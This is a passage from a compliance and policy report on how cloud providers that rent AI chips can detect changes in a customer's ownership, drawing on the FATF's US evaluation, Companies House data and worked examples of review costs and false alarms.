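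An outsider can also falsify a company's entry. Tax Policy Associates, a British research group, described a security flaw that for five months let attackers change the details of any registered company. A provider that sees an unexpected new owner should therefore ask the customer before assuming a sale took place.

A provider learns most by comparing the register with evidence that nobody copied from it, such as the name on a bank transfer, the signature on a contract or the names in a lender's documents. If a company misses a filing to confirm its details, that alone can justify a question, because the provider does not know whether the old entry is still correct.

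### Trusts and funds

In a trust, a trustee holds property for the benefit of others. The register may name only the trustee, who can be a professional with hundreds of similar roles. The person who directs the trust may instead be a beneficiary or someone with the power to dismiss the trustee. If that power passes to a new person, the register may not change.

Ownership triggers can also miss who controls a fund. The fund manager usually makes the decisions, but a large investor can have special rights under a side agreement, even with a stake well below 25 percent. The American exemption leaves a larger gap, because companies formed in the United States no longer report any owner to the federal register.

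Outsiders have had little success getting trust information in Britain. Foreign companies that own British land must register details of any trusts behind them, and since August 2025 the public has been able to apply to see the unpublished details. By the end of March 2026, Companies House had received 27 applications and approved eight. Few cloud customers would be on the register anyway, because it covers only landowners.

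A provider can ask for the pages of the trust deed or fund agreement that show who appoints and removes the trustee or manager. Many trusts will resist to protect family privacy. The provider does not need the inheritance details, so it can accept a copy with them blacked out.

### The FATF's evaluation of the United States

The FATF periodically evaluates governments, including on whether they can find out who owns companies. Its evaluation of the United States appeared on December 1, 2026, after a visit in March (FATF, 2026). *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the FATF rated American measures on ownership transparency "Low", as it had in 2016, and placed the country in enhanced follow-up, the stricter of its two monitoring processes. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that the FATF and two other international bodies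 found the United States to be falling short against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

The US otherwise did well, with high or substantial effectiveness on nine of the 11 outcomes the FATF assesses. The FATF also found that American authorities can identify beneficial owners in complex investigations. But ownership information is scattered and often unavailable in time, which limits systematic searches for the companies behind sanctions evasion and other crimes. FinCEN does not check the information that foreign companies submit.

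Lawyers, accountants and company-formation agents in the United States still lack comprehensive anti-money-laundering duties, according to the FATF. This is consistent with the first round of Global Shell Games, in which American agents rarely replied, but 274 of their 660 replies offered a company without requiring identification.

The evaluation assesses the government's access to information, which is usually much better than a cloud provider's. If federal agents struggle to find an American company's owner in time, a provider is likely to do worse, though it can withhold chips until the customer answers.

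The FATF's ratings are less useful for judging individual customers. Allred and colleagues compared its earlier ratings with the behavior of formation agents and found that a country's rating on whether authorities could find companies' owners explained less than 4 percent of the variation in agents' compliance. The FATF based those ratings mostly on laws on paper. It now also assesses effectiveness, so the newer ratings may predict behavior better, but each rating still covers a whole country and would not show which American startup has a hidden owner.

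### A hidden party from the start

Ownership triggers have nothing to detect if a company was already serving a hidden party when it opened its account. The animation studio that hands its logins to a military laboratory could keep the same owner for ten years. Its file would be accurate, and every re-screening would produce the same reassuring result.

British authorities have uncovered large-scale company formation for hidden or distant clients. Companies House describes three linked firms that helped register more than 11,000 British companies for overseas clients, most of them based in China. The three firms carried out no anti-money-laundering checks and gave the false impression that their clients ran genuine British businesses. Thousands of the companies had no real presence in Britain, and many shared a single address where mail piled up. The High Court shut down all three firms.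 Nothing in the Companies House account suggests that any of the companies rented AI chips.

A front company with real staff and customers is harder to recognize. The provider's best evidence is how the account is used, including who administers it, where they are, and whether the amount of computing fits the business. For example, an animation studio's demand should rise before a film's deadline and fall afterwards. If the studio runs hundreds of chips continuously for three months, the provider should ask what it is using them for. The use may be legitimate, since animation studios also train AI models.

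### Whether triggers catch only the careless

A determined buyer can arrange a purchase so that no recorded owner changes. Critics can therefore argue that ownership triggers catch only careless buyers, while honest customers bear the burden of the extra checks. Industry commenters made a similar objection to identity checks in 2021. The evidence on nominees and formation agents largely supports this objection when the buyer is hostile, because hiding ownership is cheap and few of the people who sell this service ask hard questions.

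Ownership triggers work well when the buyer has nothing to hide, a case the objection overlooks. For example, a Chinese company might buy a European animation studio for its films. Nobody has counted such purchases, but they are probably more common than secret ones, and the chip rules apply to both. Detecting these open purchases is a better argument for triggers than catching evaders.

Defenders of triggers can also reply that hiding a purchase takes money and effort. The money may be trivial, since Barrow's £500 (about $658) would rent 800 H100s for less than half an hour at the assumed $2 per chip-hour. The bigger obstacle is probably that the buyer must trust the nominee, who legally appears to own a valuable company and could sell it, demand more money or talk to investigators. This argument is plausible, especially for a startup worth millions, but neither Global Shell Games nor the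 British figures measure the risk.

The threat of prosecution for false statements is a weaker deterrent than it sounds. In the year to March 2026, Companies House referred or shared intelligence on 231 cases with the Insolvency Service, the agency that investigates company misconduct. Those cases led to 19 investigations. The agency won its first convictions under the identity rules in September, according to its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). A court fined three directors £80, £166 and £307, plus costs. The main offenses were acting as a director without a verified identity, or allowing someone else to do so, rather than lying about who owned a company.

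Enforcement may become tougher. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* describes the first year of verification as a transition and says decisive punishments will be possible only from November 2026. But Tax Policy Associates argued before the checks began that a foreign director whose company files false information faces no consequences in practice, since fines are easy to ignore from abroad and criminal prosecution is out of the question. The threat of punishment should work better on somebody like Ruth Calder, who lives in Britain and would have to lie repeatedly for a buyer she may hardly know. A seller who refuses to lie could stop a secret purchase even if the buyer does not fear British courts.

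The case for combining ownership checks with other signs rests more on theory than on published evidence. A hidden buyer still has to use the chips, and Megaspeed's rapid growth was a clearer warning than its change of directors. But no study has tested how well such combinations identify hidden owners of cloud customers. The bank experiment is discouraging because the banks mostly failed in their duty to treat riskier customers differently, even when the warning signs were in the email they were answering.

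## What re-screening involves and what it costs

When a provider gets an alert, a reviewer has to find out who owns the customer now and decide whether the account can continue as before. Suppose Calder Lane Animation has started training its own video models and rents 800 H100s in an American provider's data center in Ireland. The Companies House feed then shows that Ruth Calder no longer controls Calder Lane Holdings and lists no one in her place.

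### From the alert to a decision

The reviewer should first confirm that the company's ownership has changed, because the entry might be a filing mistake or somebody may have tampered with the company's details. It is safest to call someone the provider has dealt with before, on a number already in the file, because the newest administrator on the account may work for the buyer. The reviewer should ask who owns the company and since when, without suggesting an answer.

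Under FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), a bank that rechecks a customer as part of its ongoing monitoring can rely on the ownership information it already has if the customer confirms, verbally or in writing, that the information is still accurate. The bank must keep a record of the confirmation. If it knows facts that reasonably call the old information into question, it must identify and verify the owners again. A cloud provider could sensibly do the same. It could complete an annual review based on Calder Lane's assurance that nothing has changed, but if the review began because a register entry contradicted that assurance, the provider would have to verify the owners again.

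If the sale is real, the provider needs the new ownership chain and evidence for each link:

- a chart of every company and person above the studio, with exact stakes
- each company's current list of shareholders
- the page of the sale agreement that names the buyer and the date, with the price blacked out if the parties wish
- the headquarters address of the ultimate parent, and a document that supports it
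- identity documents for anyone who owns 25 percent or has control

A large buyer's lawyers will have most of this information ready. Law firms already advise chip exporters to collect similar information. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) recommends tracing customers' ultimate owners regardless of where the customers physically operate, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* recommends identifying the parent and its headquarters before shipment. A cloud provider is in a worse position than an exporter because its customer is already using the chips.

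The reviewer screens the new names, applies the ownership tests, and then compares what the studio claims to do with how it uses its chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that billing records and basic technical data would probably let a provider distinguish large-scale training from inference (running a finished model) and measure how much computing a job has used. A provider could not see finer details, such as the data a model is learning from, without access to the customer's code and data. The reviewer might therefore learn that 800 chips have spent three weeks training one model, but not whether the model is learning from cartoons or satellite images. The reviewer can learn more from a change in usage in the weeks after a sale than from the usage pattern itself.

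The table gives a reasonable decision for each of the main findings.

| Finding | Decision | Running jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The new owner is known and unrestricted, and the use fits the business | Continue and update the file | Continue |
| The documents are incomplete, but no name matches a list | Limit the account to its present size | Continue until the deadline |
| The new parent's headquarters are in China, and the account exceeds the remote-access threshold | Get a license or reduce the service | Save and stop enough of them to get below the threshold |
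| The customer gave false answers or forged documents | Suspend the account and consider telling BIS | Save, then stop |
| Blocked persons together own at least 50 percent | Stop all service and report to the Treasury | Stop at once |

Apart from the Treasury report, no general US rule requires a cloud provider to report a customer because its ownership looks suspicious. Egan and Heim proposed requiring providers to report customers who match high-risk profiles that the government would specify. A provider can still send BIS a tip. If the provider may have broken the export rules itself, voluntarily disclosing this can reduce the penalty.

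### Running jobs, holds and appeals

There appears to be no public standard for how cloud providers should hold an account during an ownership review, so the arrangements suggested here are one workable version. The mildest hold lets the customer keep its machines but not add more or raise its quota. This is a sensible default while the provider waits for documents, because most new owners are harmless and a full suspension can do serious damage.

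The damage from a sudden stop depends on the job. A training run normally saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, at regular intervals. If Calder Lane saves one every two hours, a sudden stop destroys an hour's work on average, or 800 chip-hours, worth $1,600 at the assumed $2 per chip-hour. Leaving the 800 chips idle afterwards costs far more, at 19,200 chip-hours, or $38,400, a day. If the studio instead uses the chips for inference, such as running a video service it sells, its own customers lose the service immediately.

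Leaving the jobs running during the review is also risky. Over ten days, a hostile owner would get 192,000 chip-hours, about 7 percent of what DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can restrict or shut off cloud access at any stage, which is not possible with an exported chip. But the provider cannot recall a model that the customer has already downloaded. A provider with strong evidence of deception should therefore stop the jobs before the review is complete.

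BIS has let operations continue while a legal problem remained unresolved. Export rules generally forbid anyone to use or service an item they know was exported unlawfully. Yet when BIS clarified its license requirement in May 2026, it did not require data centers that might hold unlicensed chips to stop using them. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) notes that this allowance lasts only until further notice. Crowell & Moring add that it covers genuine data center operators whose activities are consistent with the export rules. The guidance concerned how a data center got its chips, so it does not protect a provider that keeps serving a newly restricted customer. It is evidence, though, that regulators recognize the cost of an abrupt shutdown.

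A salesperson whose bonus depends on an account should not be the one who lifts a hold on it. A reviewer could recommend release, and a second person, from the legal or compliance staff, could approve it and record the reasons. Nobody at the provider can lift a legal prohibition. If the Treasury's 50 percent rule applies, service can resume only after the Treasury grants a license or the blocked owners' combined stake actually falls below 50 percent.

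Deadlines protect both the customer and the provider. The customer might have five business days to supply its documents, with one extension of the same length, and the provider might have two business days to decide after receiving them. If the provider misses its deadline, the case should go to a senior manager. If the customer were cleared automatically instead, a hostile buyer could avoid review by sending hundreds of pages and waiting.

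A customer that disputes a hold should be able to appeal to someone who did not impose it. The customer needs to know which link in the ownership chain is in doubt and what document would settle it. The provider should preserve the customer's data during the appeal, because winning is of little use if the data has been deleted. Banks may not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. Federal agencies issued a joint statement in September 2026 on how this secrecy affects communications with customers, according to NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, a list from an association of credit union supervisors. Cloud providers do not ordinarily file these reports, so they can usually explain a hold more openly than banks can, unless an investigator has lawfully required silence.

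### When the new owner is restricted

If blocked persons now own half of Calder Lane, an American provider must switch off the machines, freeze any prepaid balance instead of refunding it, and report the blocked property to the Treasury within ten business days. The studio's stored data may also count as blocked property, so the provider should get legal advice before deleting or returning it.

The result is much milder if the buyer is an unlisted corporation in Shenzhen. At the Irish data center, 800 H100s exceed the remote-access rule's threshold, but 757 do not, so the provider could remove 43 chips and keep serving the studio if no other Chinese-owned customer counts toward the total. It could also apply for a license. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese-owned customers from the rest, which could keep the sites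 from counting as one linked data center. A provider should ask BIS before splitting one customer's workload just to stay under the threshold.

A purchase of a customer by a company on the Entity List falls between these cases while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. The provider may still be able to rent chips to the customer, but before supplying any hardware or controlled software, it should investigate whether the listed owner would receive it.

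### The false-alarm problem

Most alerts will concern ordinary business sales. The figures in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and they count only alerts about real changes of owner. A hostile sale here means one in which a restricted buyer wants the account and intends to hide.

| | All 10,000 customers | The 200 largest chip users |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of owner in a year | 1,000 | 20 |
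| Hostile sales | 5 | 4 |
| Alerts, if a register shows 60 percent of changes | 600 | 12 |
| Hostile sales among the alerts | 3 | 2.4 on average |
| Proportion of alerts that are hostile | 1 in 200 | 1 in 5 |
| Staff time at four hours per alert | 2,400 hours | 48 hours |
| Staff time per hostile sale among the alerts | 800 hours | 20 hours |

If the provider re-screens only its largest users, it does 98 percent less work but misses a fifth of the hostile sales that the full program would flag. It could spend 20 hours on each of the 12 remaining alerts, including interviews and a close look at usage, and still use only a tenth of the time the full program requires. Reviews may also be less careful in the full program, because a reviewer who has cleared 199 harmless sales may not look hard at the next one.

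A better register would not solve this. If it shows a fraction *s* of all changes, and hostile sales are as visible as others, the proportion of hostile alerts is

(hostile sales × *s*) / (all changes × *s*) = hostile sales / all changes

A register with a higher detection rate would find more of the hostile sales, but each would take just as much work to find, because the number of alerts would rise in proportion. Even a perfect register would produce 1,000 alerts with five hostile sales among them, which is still 1 in 200.

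Hostile sales are probably less visible than others, which worsens the results. If the register shows 60 percent of ordinary sales but only 20 percent of hostile ones, the full program produces 598 alerts, one of them for a hostile sale. The smaller program produces about ten alerts, 0.8 of them for hostile sales, or 1 in 13. Software could clear most alerts cheaply by checking the new names against lists, but a hostile buyer's nominee would pass that check.

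The smaller program's advantage depends on the assumption that four of the five hostile buyers want a large account. If they chose companies at random, only 0.1 of the five purchases would involve one of the 200 largest users in an average year, and alerts about those users would be no more likely to involve a hostile buyer than other alerts. No published data show whether the assumption is correct. It is reasonable for buyers who want to train large models, because a small account would not justify the price of a company.

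These figures also leave out open purchases, for which triggers work best. If 15 more of the 1,000 buyers were Chinese companies buying openly, the register would show nine of those sales. Then 12 of the 600 alerts, or 1 in 50, would involve a restricted buyer or a parent that matters under the chip rules. Many of those customers would use too few chips for the new parent to make any legal difference, which is another reason to review the largest accounts first.

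### A compute threshold and the accounts below it

Egan and Heim's KYC scheme would apply only above a compute threshold, and Heim and colleagues also argued that oversight through providers can focus on a small set of important customers. FinCEN has similarly proposed that banks direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*.

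Egan and Heim would measure the total number of operations a customer performs, which a provider can estimate from the chip-hours on its bills. If each of Calder Lane's 800 chips averages an assumed 400 trillion operations per second, a 30-day month comes to

800 × 30 × 24 × 3,600 × 400 trillion ≈ 8.3 × 10²³ operations

The executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025 set its main reporting threshold for AI models at 10²⁶ operations. Calder Lane would need about ten years to perform that many, so a threshold at that level would never cover it, even though the studio exceeds the threshold in the remote-access rule. The number of chips a customer can use at once is the better measure for re-screening. The provider knows that number before the new owner does anything, and the measure also covers an account with a large quota that has been idle for months.

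A provider might set its own threshold at 100 H100s or the equivalent, well below the legal one, because several Chinese-owned customers may count together. It should also lower that number as chips become more powerful. Egan and Heim wanted the government to reassess its threshold periodically, because more efficient training methods produce a more capable model from the same computing power.

In the illustration, the 9,800 customers who remain below the threshold have 980 changes of owner, one of which is a hostile sale. That sale might give a hacker a few machines, which a threshold designed around AI training would not prevent. A patient buyer could also acquire eight companies with 95 H100s each and control 760 chips without any account reaching 100. The provider could add those accounts together only if it knew they had the same owner, which it has not checked. Shared administrators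 or payment details might reveal the connection if the accounts are all with one provider, but if the buyer spreads them across eight, perhaps none of the providers would notice. Egan and Heim therefore called for cooperation between providers, and for government guidance on how they can share information without breaking antitrust law.

The Treasury's 50 percent rule has no minimum account size, so a provider should still screen the names it has on file for small accounts and act when it hears that one of those customers has been sold. It can also ask for the current ownership chain when an account first crosses the size threshold. This would catch a buyer who acquires a small company and then asks for more chips.

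### Startups and small providers

Startups produce false alarms because they raise money by issuing shares. Suppose two founders each own half of a company, and new investors receive 20 percent of the enlarged company in each funding round. Each founder's stake falls to 40 percent, then 32, 25.6 and about 20.5. After the fourth round, both founders fall below a 25 percent ownership threshold, although neither has sold a share and they may still run the company together.

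A funding round also produces other changes that can look like signs of a takeover. Within a month, the startup may appoint a finance chief, change its bank and ask for several times as many chips. A hold then would be especially harmful, because the startup probably raised the money to train a larger model.

The provider can avoid much of this by agreeing on a procedure with the startup before the funding round. The startup would send its capitalization table, which lists who owns which shares and options, and a list of any new rights to appoint directors. If no investor gains control or reaches 25 percent, and the names raise no concern, the reviewer could approve the ownership change and the extra chips together. Investors sometimes insist on confidentiality until they announce a deal, so the provider may have to limit which staff can read the table.

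Small providers get fewer alerts but often have nobody trained to deal with them. At the illustration's rates, a provider with 300 customers would get 18 alerts a year, or 72 hours of work. An office manager with a checklist could manage that unless a customer's ownership chain ran through places like Luxembourg and the British Virgin Islands. The provider would then need an outside lawyer, whose bill might exceed the profit from a small account.

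Heim and colleagues expected oversight to have little effect on competition, because it would apply only to providers that can support large-scale AI work and to customers spending tens of millions of dollars or more. The remote-access threshold is lower. A company with one megawatt of servers in Malaysia can exceed it by serving a single customer, and a buyer looking for a lenient provider might well choose such a company. Small providers can reasonably skip most of the monitoring described here for all but their few largest customers. They could contractually require those customers to notify them if they are sold, call them every quarter, and pay a lawyer to review any new foreign parent.

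### Triggers, fixed dates or both

A fixed-date review finds changes that produced no alert, but it may come months after the sale. The next table compares three approaches for the 200 largest users and their 20 changes of owner. The assumptions are that triggers find 60 percent of changes after 45 days, and that an annual review finds 80 percent of the changes the provider does not yet know about, on average six months after they happen.

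| Approach | Reviews in a year | Changes found | Average delay for those found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers only | 12 | 12 | 45 days |
| Annual reviews only | 200 | 16 | 6 months |
| Both | 212 | About 18 | 3 months |

For the largest users, combining triggers with annual reviews is probably worth the extra work, since 200 reviews of four hours each take 800 hours, less than half a year of one employee's time. Annual reviews of all 10,000 customers would take 40,000 hours, and most would find no change, so small accounts can rely on triggers and routine name screening. The combined result overstates how often hostile buyers would be caught, because someone who keeps a sale out of the register will probably lie in the annual review as well.

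Banks, for comparison, used to have to identify a company's owners again every time it opened another account, even if it had opened one the day before. Since FinCEN's order of February 2026, they have had to do so only when a company opens its first account, when they learn facts that cast doubt on the old information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed adding the change to its permanent rules. WilmerHale welcomed the proposal, saying that collecting the same information repeatedly had little value and caused much friction for customers. The FDIC (2026), a federal bank regulator, also welcomed it, and its chairman argued that greater flexibility would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats.

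The change supports triggers that provide some evidence about ownership. Opening a second bank account is almost no evidence that a company has been sold, and neither is starting a new project in an existing cloud account. A request for 500 more H100s makes a mistake about the owner more serious, even if it is weak evidence of a sale. FinCEN also kept the duty to act on evidence that contradicts the ownership information on file, and its existing guidance treats a possible change of ownership that a bank notices during normal monitoring as a reason to update that information.
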